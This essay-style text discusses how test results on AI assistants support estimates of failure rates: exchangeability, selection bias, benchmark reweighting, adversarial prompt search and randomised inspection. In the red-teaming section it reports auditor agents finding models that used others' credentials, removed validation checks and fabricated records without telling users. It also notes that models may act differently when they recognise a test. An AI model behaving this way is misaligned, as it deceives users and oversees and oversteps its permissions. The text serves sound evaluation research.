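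Choosing a set helps even less with a single case. A set that contains only the Portuguese question is calibrated only if the forecast is 0 or 1 and turns out to be right. Höltgen prefers to evaluate policies instead of single predictions, so he thinks Jolie was right to treat the 87% as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on a model. He admits that someone who makes only a few grave decisions can't hope for calibration. He argues that a good record still gives some reason to trust the next forecast, but that it may be wise to be more cautious than the forecast alone would suggest. Someone who has one Portuguese question and time to check the answer should probably do so, since forecasts as high as 20% fit the broad averages.

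## How cases were selected for the test

The evaluators in the 1,000-prompt test chose their prompts by lottery, so they didn't have to rely on their own judgement that the cases were exchangeable. If they draw prompts one at a time from last month's 400,000, any prompt is as likely to come up first as last, so every order of the same 1,000 prompts is equally probable. This holds even if most of the failures come from one language or one afternoon, because a prompt's language and time don't affect when it is drawn.

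If the evaluators drew a 1,001st prompt in the same lottery, it would be exchangeable with the first 1,000. But if a hospital buys the assistant next month, none of the hospital's prompts will have been in the pool, so the lottery gives no reason to think the assistant will fail on them as often as it did on the tested ones. The evaluators would need other evidence, such as a record of what hospital staff ask.

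Random selection doesn't have to involve real chance. Evaluators usually draw prompts with a computer program that produces the same "random" list every time it starts from the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* notes that the rationale for random sampling may not require chance, as long as the sample is representative. Evaluators can't check directly whether the sample is representative, because they don't have results for the untested prompts. They trust the program because its list has no connection with which prompts fail.

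### The Williams–Stove argument

Most of what people know about the world comes from cases that nobody selected at random. Donald Williams, in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove, in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986), argued that a large sample is good evidence about its population even without random selection.

Williams was answering Hume. We can't deduce facts about unobserved cases from observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that past success can't justify the inference either, because arguing that unobserved cases have usually resembled observed ones assumes what needs to be proved. Williams wanted a purely mathematical argument whose conclusion was a probability.

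1. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, and you know nothing else that matters, the probability that you will pull out a red ball is 99%.
2. Most large samples resemble their population. Stove used samples of 250,000. At least 99% of all possible samples of that size have a rate within one percentage point of the population's, however large the population is and whatever its rate. (He could have used much smaller samples, since about 16,600 cases are enough.)
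3. Imagine a barrel that contains every possible sample of this size. Williams called it the "hyper-population". Taking a sample is like pulling one item out of this barrel, and at least 99% of the items match the population.
4. So the probability that your sample matches the population is at least 99%. If the sample matches the population, the population also matches the sample. You can therefore be 99% confident that the population's rate is within a point of the one you observed.

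The argument is weaker for smaller tests. If 1.2% of last month's prompts fail, about 89% of the possible samples of 1,000 prompts have a failure rate within half a percentage point of 1.2%.

Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend the argument and stress that it works without reversing the reasoning from population to sample, which Bernoulli and Laplace thought necessary. The fourth step is a direct inference about samples instead of balls.

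Like any direct inference, an inference from a test frequency to a single case can be defeated by further information about that case. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives the example of someone who knows that 999 of the 1,000 balls in an urn are white, but also knows that her hand is in a compartment that holds only the black one, so she can't infer that she will probably draw a white ball.

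### Does the selection have to be fair?

Many critics have objected that the fourth step assumes fair selection. Most large samples may be representative, but this doesn't help if the way you collect samples tends to produce unrepresentative ones. In his review of Stove's book, Marcus Giaquinto imagined that many ravens aren't black but live in remote places and are hard to spot. Our sample would then probably be unrepresentative. Another reviewer, M. B. Brown, added that any evidence of fair sampling would itself be inductive, which brings back Hume's circularity problem. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the rationality of induction*, likewise argued that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption about randomness, and that Hume's thesis survives once the assumption is stated.

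Campbell and Franklin reply that you only need to have no reason to think a sample is biased; you don't need to know that it is unbiased. If you send a dog to fetch a ball from the barrel with 99 red ones, and you know that someone has trained it to avoid red, you can't expect a red ball. But the mere possibility of such training shouldn't worry you, because the dog could just as well have learned to avoid any other colour.

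They also argue that the critics rely on the same reasoning. Someone who insists on a lottery still has to argue that most large samples drawn by lottery match the population, that this is a large sample drawn by lottery, and that it therefore probably matches. If that argument is acceptable, they see no reason to reject the same argument starting from "most large samples match".

The two arguments have the same form, but one is much easier to defeat. "Samples that the seller of the system supplied" is a narrower class than "large samples", and the share of representative samples in it may be far lower. If the evaluators draw the prompts by lottery, the seller can't influence which ones they get.

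Indurkhya gives an example in which this matters. You stand outside a sealed room that holds a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes you a ball through a slot, then takes it back. They do this 3,000 times, and the ball is black 95% of the time. Indurkhya thinks a rational person would be reluctant to conclude that about 95% of the balls in the room are black, since the person inside could be using the same two balls over and over. Campbell and Franklin agree, but they attribute the reluctance to the suspicious set-up, because they think a suspected trick is a reason to distrust a sample.

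This answers a sceptic who only imagines that a sample might be biased. It is less useful to people who test AI systems, because they usually have a definite reason to suspect bias. A seller may leave out bad results, and benchmark designers may prefer questions that are difficult for current models. Campbell and Franklin themselves recommend *stratified* samples, which deliberately cover different sorts of people, for opinion polling, because opinions are known to vary from suburb to suburb. Failure rates also vary between kinds of prompt.

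Farmers' trials raise a similar issue. Researchers who compare two varieties of seed decide by lottery which plot gets which. Campbell and Franklin say they do this because soil is known to vary across a field, and point out that nobody randomises for the colour of the seed packets. That is true, but a lottery over plots also protects against differences nobody has thought of, such as a buried drain.

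According to *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, the fourth step is valid if any particular representative sample is as likely to be yours as any particular unrepresentative one. You can meet this condition without choosing at random. Suppose a tube holds 100 white balls in single file, and someone picks one position by lottery and paints that ball black. If you always take the ball at the left-hand end, the probability that yours is white is 99%. So testing only past prompts doesn't by itself rule out the inference to future ones.

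But someone has to show that the condition holds. In the paper's example, a demon secretly supplies an unrepresentative sample. If you think the probability that this has happened is more than 1%, you can't be 99% confident that your sample is representative. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone can rule out such a probability without relying on the principle of indifference, which can equally well assign the demon a probability of one half.

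In testing, a sales department may play the demon's role by removing failures from the results. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% probability that a seller has removed enough failures to make its results unrepresentative. She can then be at most 90% confident that they are representative, even if the seller tested ten million prompts. Finding out how the seller selected the cases would help her more than further results of the same kind. Asking for that information is a weaker version of Levi's demand for known selection chances.

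### Monty Hall and coarsening at random

Evaluators who know how the evidence was selected can account for the selection. The Monty Hall problem shows how much this knowledge matters. One of three doors hides a car, and the other two hide goats. You choose door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Should you switch to door 2?

*Naive conditioning* rules out door 3 and gives each of the other two doors a probability of 1/2. Whether that is right depends on how Monty chose which door to open.

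| How Monty chooses | Probability for door 1 | Probability for door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat, and tosses a coin if he can open either door | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Always shows a goat, and opens door 3 if he can | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always shows a goat, and opens door 2 if he can | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin between doors 2 and 3, and might have revealed the car | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In 300 imagined games for the first row, the car is behind door 1 in 100, and Monty opens door 3 in about 50 of those. The car is behind door 2 in another 100, and in those he has to open door 3. In the last 100 the car is behind door 3, so he never opens it. You therefore see a goat behind door 3 in about 150 games, and the car is behind door 1 in only about 50 of them.

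The probability that an assistant will fail on your prompt can depend on how someone chose which test result to show you. Suppose it fails on exactly one of three prompts, each equally likely, and you plan to use the first. The seller shows you that it passes the third. If the seller was always going to show you a pass from the other two prompts, and would have tossed a coin if both were passes, the probability that your prompt fails is still 1/3. If the seller chose between those two prompts by tossing a coin, and would have shown you the result even if it was a failure, the probability is 1/2.

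Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, set out exactly when you can ignore the selection procedure. The condition is called *coarsening at random*, because the procedure starts with the full truth and reveals only that it lies in some set of possibilities *U*. Naive conditioning on *U* is correct if and only if

P(you are told *U* | *w*) = P(you are told *U* | *w*′)

for every two possibilities *w* and *w*′ in *U* that have a positive probability. You must be equally likely to receive this report whichever of the remaining possibilities is true.

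In the first row of the table, you see a goat behind door 3 with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, and with probability 1 if it is behind door 2. The condition fails, so naive conditioning gives the wrong answer. In the last row, both probabilities are 1/2 and the condition holds. It also holds in the second row, but only because Monty opened door 3. If he had opened door 2, you could have been sure that the car was behind door 3. Grünwald and Halpern show that if the host always reveals a goat, no habit can make naive conditioning correct whichever of the two doors he opens.

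Naive conditioning goes wrong here because the possible reports overlap. *Safe Probability* (2016) points out that Monty tells you either "door 1 or 2" or "door 1 or 3", and door 1 is in both. If the possible reports never overlap, naive conditioning is always safe. If they do, you can make it safe by choosing a question without regard to the truth and then reporting the answer, whatever it is. In the last row of the table, Monty flips a coin to choose the question "Is the car behind this door?" A lottery over prompts works the same way, provided the evaluators publish every result.

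Statisticians use a version of this condition for missing data. Suppose a company runs the 1,000-prompt test and gets 10 failures, a rate of 1%, but publishes only 500 results, with 2 failures. The published failure rate is 0.4%, which is too low because the company published 498 of its 990 passes but only 2 of its 10 failures. If failures and passes had been equally likely to be published, the published rate would be a fair estimate of the rate in the whole test.

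Readers can't detect this from the published results. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved that any pattern of reports is compatible with coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern add that the condition sometimes holds only if you give zero probability to things you had considered possible. That can be a reason to reject the condition, but the reason comes from what you already knew, not from the reports.

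### Reweighting a benchmark

Selection often depends on something the evaluators have recorded, such as the topic of a prompt. In that case they can correct for it. Suppose half the prompts in a benchmark ask for help with code, and the assistant fails on 4% of these and 0.25% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.25% = 2.125%.

In use, only a fifth of prompts ask for code. Keeping the two failure rates and changing the shares gives

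0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%.

The benchmark's mix is acceptable if everyone knows about it. A benchmark of 500 coding and 500 other prompts, reweighted in this way, estimates the 1% failure rate with a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, compared with about 0.31 points for a simple random sample of 1,000 prompts. The benchmark is more precise because it includes more coding prompts, whose results are hardest to predict. But the advantage disappears if the imbalance is too great. With 950 coding prompts and 50 others, the standard error is about 0.58 points, because the evaluators have to estimate the failure rate for four-fifths of use from only 50 cases.

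Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each category is the same in the benchmark as in use. This would be false if the coding problems chosen for the benchmark were unusually hard. If ordinary coding prompts fail only 1% of the time, the rate in use is 0.4%, and no change to the shares of the two categories would reveal it. The evaluators could divide coding prompts by difficulty and reweight again, but they would need to know how common each level of difficulty is in use.

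### When the selection rule is unknown

Sometimes the evaluators know the failure rates for coding and non-coding prompts but not how often users send each kind. If the two rates stay fixed, the overall rate must lie between 0.25% and 4%. If they know that between 10% and 40% of users' prompts ask for code, the range narrows to about 0.6% to 1.75%. If the benchmark contains no non-coding prompts, it gives no failure rate for them, so the overall rate in use could be anything from 0.8% to 80.8%, even when a fifth of prompts are known to ask for code.

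The reader of the company's 500 published results is in a similar position. If she knows that the company ran 1,000 prompts but not how it decided what to publish, the failure rate in the full test could be anything from 0.2% to 50.2%. If she is sure that the company was no more likely to publish a failure than a pass, the lower limit rises to 0.4%.

An assumption about the strength of the bias can narrow such ranges much more, but it is hard to justify. Suppose a benchmark has a 1% failure rate, and failing prompts were between half and twice as likely to be included as passing ones. Apart from sampling error, the failure rate in the pool the prompts were chosen from is then between about 0.5% and 2%.

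A range of probabilities can be enough to make a decision. If you know that Monty always shows a goat but not which door he prefers, the probability that the car is behind door 1, your original choice, could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Switching is never worse than staying, so you should switch. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) develops rules for updating when the selection mechanism is unknown and naive conditioning gives the wrong answer. These ranges become much less useful when someone picks cases to cause failures.

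### Benchmark failures and real conversations

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of cases with a binary outcome, such as pass or fail. They object to calling this share a probability of unsafe behaviour, partly because benchmarks ignore how often each kind of request occurs in real life. They propose a "calibrated frequency":

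(1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real conversations.

To demonstrate it, they took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user interactions with chatbots. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, with an added column that applies them to a month's traffic of 400,000 prompts:

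| Category | Not refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Calibrated frequency | Expected in 400,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1.15% | 4,600 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 0.12% | 480 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 27 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 4 |

(A summary table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. The figures here follow its full results, which fit the formula.)

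On the benchmark, the model's failure rate for sexual content is about 1.3 times its rate for violence. After the adjustment, the figure for sexual content is nearly ten times the figure for violence.

Yu and colleagues say that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but the ranking can change when categories are combined. Averaged over these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests and the smaller of two Llama 3 models refused 83%. But Llama refused more of the requests for sexual content, which are by far the most common, so its calibrated failure frequencies add up to about 1.4% of all queries, compared with about 2.0% for Opus.

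Like any reweighting, the method assumes that the model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's. This is doubtful here, because language models wrote most of AIR 2024's prompts, with human review. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge sampling bias in WildChat. They aim to show that prevalence can change an assessment of risk, not to estimate risks precisely. A company could avoid some of these problems by testing on its own users' conversations.

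The calibrated frequency also leaves out severity, so one answer about self-harm counts the same as one about sex. Yu and colleagues include severity in another calculation, which estimates a company's legal costs from copyright violations. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate (0.6%) by the share of queries that use known tricks to get around a model's rules (1%), the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit or payment (0.2%), the number of queries a year (about 3.65 million), and the damages ($31,591). The result is on the order of $10,000 a year.

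They present this only as an illustration. They had no figure for how many of the trick queries concern copyright, so they counted all of them. If only one in a hundred does, the estimate falls to about $140. Another error makes the estimate too low. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, but expected costs depend on the ordinary average, which a few huge awards push up. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, as the paper's figures suggest, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high.

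Their most recent example compares chatbots' answers to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave answers below the standard for "good" 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The estimate assumes that teenagers bring the same mix of problems to each chatbot, equally often. If teenagers in the worst trouble prefer one chatbot, the ratio could be quite different.

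## When an adversary chooses the case

A lottery protects evaluators because the draw is unrelated to which prompts fail. People who want a particular result choose prompts deliberately. A user who wants a harmful answer looks for a prompt that will produce one. A tester whose job is to find failures does the same, but before release and to report them. A seller who wants a clean report tries to keep the failures away from the tester. Whether a 1% failure rate still means anything then depends on what the chooser knows and who has to move first.

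### What the chooser knows

Suppose 1% of the prompts in a large pool fail, always the same ones, and someone who wants a failure picks a prompt. If he knows nothing about which ones fail, the probability that his prompt fails is still 1%. In symbols,

P(chosen prompt fails) = Σ P(he chooses *j*) × P(*j* fails | he chooses *j*),

where the sum runs over all the prompts *j* in the pool. Since he doesn't know which prompts fail, his choice of *j* is no evidence about *j*. The second factor is therefore 1% for every prompt, by direct inference from the pool. The first factors add up to 1, so the total is 1%. His motive doesn't appear in the formula. He could pick the first prompt or the longest one, as long as position and length have no connection with failure.

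Persistence helps him, though. In 100 independent blind tries, he finds at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An adversary who knows one failing prompt can choose it every time, so the probability that a prompt fails, given that he chose it, is 1. The pool can still be exchangeable for you, because you may have no idea which prompts fail, and swapping any two of them may not change your probabilities. But his choice breaks the symmetry between the chosen prompt and the others, because the label "the one he chose" is evidence about the result, unlike a label such as "case 17".

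Most choosers know something in between. Suppose an adversary has a filter that flags 90% of failing prompts and 5% of passing ones. If he sends a flagged prompt, it fails with probability

(0.01 × 0.9)/(0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

Six independent tries with the filter give him the same 63% chance as 100 blind ones.

Seeing earlier results doesn't by itself help an adversary choose the next case. Kallenberg (1988), in *Spreading and Predictable Sampling in Exchangeable Sequences and Processes*, proved that if the cases are exchangeable, and someone decides which one to try next using only the results so far, the results have the same distribution as if they had taken the cases in order. In his lecture slides, *Basic Symmetries and Representations*, he poses a related puzzle. You turn over a shuffled deck one card at a time and must bet once, at a moment of your choice, that the next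 card will be red. Whatever you have seen, the next card and the bottom card are equally likely to be red, so your chance of winning is the same as if you had bet on the bottom card. The bottom card is red with probability 1/2, so every strategy wins with probability 1/2.

If a tester adapts to earlier results and, over many tries, finds failures at well above the base rate, they are probably using something that breaks exchangeability, such as the topic of a prompt. For example, if coding prompts fail 4% of the time, a tester who notices this and sends 100 of them has a 98% chance of finding at least one failure.

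A few informed adversaries can raise the failure rate in use. If one prompt in 50 comes from someone who knows how to cause a failure, and the rest fail 1% of the time, the overall rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. Adversaries deliberately choose prompts that a neutral test would almost never draw. Kaur points out that even a test without failures doesn't limit the failure rate in use unless something links the test to use, because use might be concentrated on such prompts.

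### Failures found by searching

Testers search for failures because neutral samples miss rare ones. In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes giving AI "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. The agents change the task or its setting, observe how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

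Findings like these show that the failures exist. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model can produce a certain harmful output with the hypothesis that it can't. If the procedure falsely reports a reproduced failure with probability ε, a finding favours the first hypothesis by a factor of up to 1/ε, which is 100 if ε is 1%. Passes, however many there are, would be much weaker evidence for the second hypothesis if the failures are rare enough, because the passes would then be almost as likely under either hypothesis.

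The better an adversary is at finding failures, the less a success reveals about how common they are. Suppose assistant A fails on one prompt in 100 and assistant B on one in a million. A searcher who can always find a failing prompt if one exists will find a failure in both, so success doesn't favour either rate. A tester who tries 1,000 random prompts will almost certainly find a failure in A but has only a 0.1% chance of finding one in B, so a failure found this way favours the higher rate by about 1,000 to 1.

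The number of failures an adversary finds doesn't establish the failure rate. Forty failures might reflect a high rate, a long search, or one weakness that the adversary exploited forty times.

OpenAI says that when audits expose gaps in its existing tests, it validates the findings and builds fixed tests from them, which it uses to compare models and check mitigations. Such a test can detect whether an old problem has returned, but it can also make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of prompts, and their failures are independent. If the testers collect 100 prompts on which the old model fails, the new model will fail on about one of them and look 100 times safer, although the two are equally safe. To avoid this, the testers could search both models equally hard for failures, or compare them on prompts chosen without regard to how either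 model responds.

A search can also find nothing. Kaur shows that this is evidence of safety only if the search would succeed more often on an unsafe system than on a safe one. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a search finds a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the probability that it finds one in a safe system. After *n* independent searches that all find nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

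((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates, with an added column for someone who began 50% confident that the system was unsafe.

| Success rate on unsafe systems | Success rate on safe systems | Searches that found nothing | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by | Confidence in "unsafe" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
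| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 | 50% |

One failed search of the first kind is stronger evidence of safety than five of the second, even though both kinds succeed equally often on unsafe systems. Kaur calculates that it is also about as strong as the evidence from 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark when the question is whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A search might succeed on 85% of safe systems because its grader raises false alarms, or because "safe" systems also fail occasionally and a skilled searcher finds the failures. So a high success rate on unsafe systems is not enough to make a failed search reassuring.

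Here *n* is the number of whole searches, each started afresh, not the number of prompts within a search. Kaur suggests estimating *q*₁ with a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous capability. This method overstates the value of the search if the model under test behaves differently when it recognises a test. *q*₀ is harder to estimate because testers need a model they already know to be acceptable. OpenAI plans to make adversarial auditing a core source of evidence for its *safety cases*, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It would need estimates of both rates to use audits that find nothing as evidence.

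### The worst of many prompts

Someone who tries enough prompts will come across unusually dangerous ones, even without a clever search. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how dangerous the worst of many prompts will be, using a test too small to include that prompt.

A prompt that passed the test may still have a small *elicitation probability*, *p*, the chance that it produces a bad answer.

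1. Measure *p* for each test prompt. This can mean running the prompt many times, or calculating from the model's own word probabilities how likely it is to give one particular bad answer.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out what share of the test prompts scored at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
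5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel shape, which makes the line approximately straight.

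If the line is straight, −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce a bad answer about 2% of the time.

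The method also estimates the chance of at least one bad answer among *n* prompts, each used once. This chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to produce a bad answer. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is about 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude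 on average.

The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 1/2.

These results are good for such small tests, but they rest on a strong assumption. Jones and colleagues draw the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, and the adversaries they simulate don't adapt. So the forecast covers someone who draws 90,000 prompts from the tester's source and keeps the most dangerous one, but not someone who studies each answer to write a better prompt, since those prompts no longer come from that source. Even a large random sample may contain nothing close to the most dangerous prompt that exists.

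Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. They also point out that testers who search directly for the most dangerous prompt may find a failure too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss a common one because they searched among the wrong prompts.

### Randomised inspection

Testers have an advantage when the adversary has to act before they choose what to test. Suppose a seller hides one fault among 100 items, and an inspector has time to check 10. If she always checks the first 10 and he knows it, he puts the fault in item 11 and she never finds it. If she draws 10 items at random after he has hidden the fault, each item has a 10% chance of being in her sample, so she has a 10% chance of finding the fault wherever he put it.

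The inspector doesn't need to assume anything about the seller's habits, because the probability comes entirely from her own random draw. She also can't do better than 10% against a careful seller, because if he places the fault at random, any 10 items she checks will include it with probability 10%.

So the inspector can guarantee herself at least a 10% chance of catching the seller, and the seller can hold her to at most 10%. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the players' best guarantees are always equal in a game with two players and a finite number of moves, if one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise (the *minimax theorem*). The guarantees can differ if the players can't randomise. For example, an inspector who must announce her 10 items in advance can't guarantee any chance of catching the seller, while a seller who must announce his hiding place will certainly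 be caught.

The best lottery is sometimes uneven. Suppose the inspector can check only one of two components, and a fault she misses will cost $3 million in the payments system or $1 million in the search page. If she tosses a fair coin, the seller can put the fault in the payments system and cause an expected loss of $1.5 million. If she checks payments with probability 3/4, the expected loss is $0.75 million wherever he puts the fault (1/4 of $3 million, or 3/4 of $1 million). She can't guarantee a lower expected loss, because if he puts the fault in payments with probability 1/4, the expected loss is $0.75 million whichever component she checks.

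Random inspection works much better against widespread faults than against a single one. With five faults among the 100 items, the inspector's chance of finding at least one rises to 42%. Evaluators who draw 1,000 prompts at random from 400,000 have a 0.25% chance of finding a single hidden failure. If 4,000 of the prompts fail, their chance of finding at least one is above 99.99%.

All of this depends on the seller not knowing the sample in advance. A computer program's repeatable "random" list is good enough when nobody is trying to avoid it, but useless against a seller who knows the number the program starts from.

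The 10% chance of finding the fault also applies only before the inspection. Suppose the inspector checks 10 items and finds nothing. If the seller placed the fault at random, each of the other 90 items now has a 1/90 probability of containing it. If he chose deliberately, the probability that item 11 contains the fault depends on how he chose, and her random selection of items to check provides no information about that.

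In use, the order is usually reversed, because the company releases its assistant and the adversary studies it before choosing a prompt. The company can regain some protection by randomising after he has chosen. Suppose it has three versions of the assistant, and no prompt makes more than one of them fail. If it picks a version at random after each prompt arrives, each prompt has at most a 1/3 chance of causing a failure, even if the adversary knows all three versions perfectly. But if he can send the same prompt ten times, the chance of at least one failure can be as high as 98%.

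### Forecasts against an adversary

An adversary may also control a whole sequence of results. Mathematicians usually describe this as a game about the weather. Each day a forecaster announces a probability of rain, and then a second player, who may be hostile, decides whether it rains. The forecaster wants to be calibrated, which means, for example, that it rains on about 30% of the days when she says 30%.

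If a forecaster uses a fixed rule, nature can work out each forecast in advance and make it wrong. Nature makes it rain whenever the forecast probability of rain is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) traces this argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, and refers to Dawid's comments on a paper by David Oakes. Vovk and Shafer show that a gambler who knew what nature was doing could double his money every day by betting at the forecaster's odds.

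Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, was answering a question that Dawid had raised. Dawid had shown in 1982 that a forecaster who starts with a prior and updates it consistently must be certain that she will turn out to be calibrated. He wondered whether some prior might make her calibrated whatever happens. Oakes proved that none does. Whatever forecast *x* the prior leads to, let nature make it rain with probability

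*f*(*x*) = *x* + 1/2 if *x* is at most 1/2, and *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x* if *x* is larger.

A forecast of 30% is followed by rain 80% of the time, and a forecast of 70% is followed by rain 30% of the time. No forecast is correct, because *f*(*x*), the probability of rain after a forecast of *x*, never equals *x*. This is possible only because *f* jumps at 1/2. If *f* changed continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would match the resulting probability of rain, and the forecaster could announce it.

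Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved, however, that a forecaster who may randomise can bring her forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as she likes, whatever sequence nature picks. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual adversary in this literature as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the result of her randomisation. Randomising protects the forecaster, as it does the inspector, because her opponent can't foresee the result.

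Vovk and Shafer derive their own result, which covers other statistical tests as well as calibration, from the minimax theorem. For calibration, the argument is roughly that if the forecaster knew the probability of rain nature had chosen for today, she could announce it, so she has a good reply to every strategy of nature's. By the minimax theorem, she also has one randomised strategy that does well against all of them, which she can use without knowing what nature will do.

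A simple procedure shows how this can work. Suppose she uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

1. For each forecast, she records how far the frequency of rain has been above or below it. If some forecast has been exactly right, or she has never used it, she announces that one.
2. Otherwise, the frequency must be above the forecast at 0% and below it at 100%. Somewhere between them are two neighbouring forecasts, *p* and *p*′, where *p* has been too low and *p*′ too high. Call the sizes of these errors *e* and *e*′.
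3. She announces *p* with probability *w* and *p*′ with probability 1 − *w*, choosing *w* so that *we* = (1 − *w*)*e*′.

Suppose it has rained on 46% of the days when she said 40%, and on 47% of the days when she said 50%. The errors are 6 points and 3 points, so she says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain makes the record for 40% worse and the record for 50% better, and a dry day does the opposite. If *x* is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, the main part of the expected change in her total squared calibration error is

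2*we*(*x* − *p*) − 2(1 − *w*)*e*′(*x* − *p*′) = 2*we*(*p*′ − *p*).

The weather, *x*, has cancelled out, so this part is the same size whether nature chooses rain or sun. When the smaller terms are included, the typical error settles at no more than half the gap between neighbouring forecasts, which is 5 points here. With a finer scale, this limit is smaller but the error takes longer to settle.

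The forecaster can do this without knowing anything about the weather, which is also the weakness of the result. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of weather that alternates between rain and sun. Someone who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated in the long run, and so is someone who correctly alternates between 100% and 0%, though only the second knows what will happen tomorrow. They conclude that squared error is a better test of expertise than calibration, because the first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.

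They also show how to correct an expert's forecasts without losing the expertise. Each time the expert says 70%, you instead announce how often it has rained on earlier days when the expert said 70%. In the long run, this lowers the squared error by at least the expert's calibration error, even if an adversary picks both the forecasts and the weather. But the improvement is an average over days, so the corrected forecast for any particular day may be worse than the original.

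### Ranges that correct themselves

Conformal prediction, which ordinarily requires exchangeable cases, has a similar extension. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) use feedback instead of assuming exchangeability.

Suppose the automatic grader gives a range for the expert's mark on each answer, and the evaluators learn the true mark afterwards. They want the ranges to miss 5% of the time. Instead of always calculating a range with a 5% nominal miss rate, they use an adjustable rate α*ₜ* for answer *t*, and update it by

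α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(0.05 − err*ₜ*),

where err*ₜ* is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't. Here γ is the size of the adjustment (in Carnap's rule it stood for a prior probability). With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, each miss lowers the nominal rate by 0.475 percentage points, which makes the next range wider. Each success raises it by 0.025 points. One miss therefore balances 19 successes.

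The proof takes only a few lines. If the nominal rate falls below 0, the method returns "any mark at all", which can't miss, so the rate goes up again. If it rises above 1, the method returns an empty range, which must miss, so the rate goes down. The rate can therefore never leave the interval from −γ to 1 + γ. But its total change after *T* answers is γ times the difference between 0.05*T* and the number of misses. Since the total change is limited, the difference is limited too. Starting from a nominal rate of 5%, the observed miss rate differs from 5% by at most

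(0.95 + γ)/(*T*γ).

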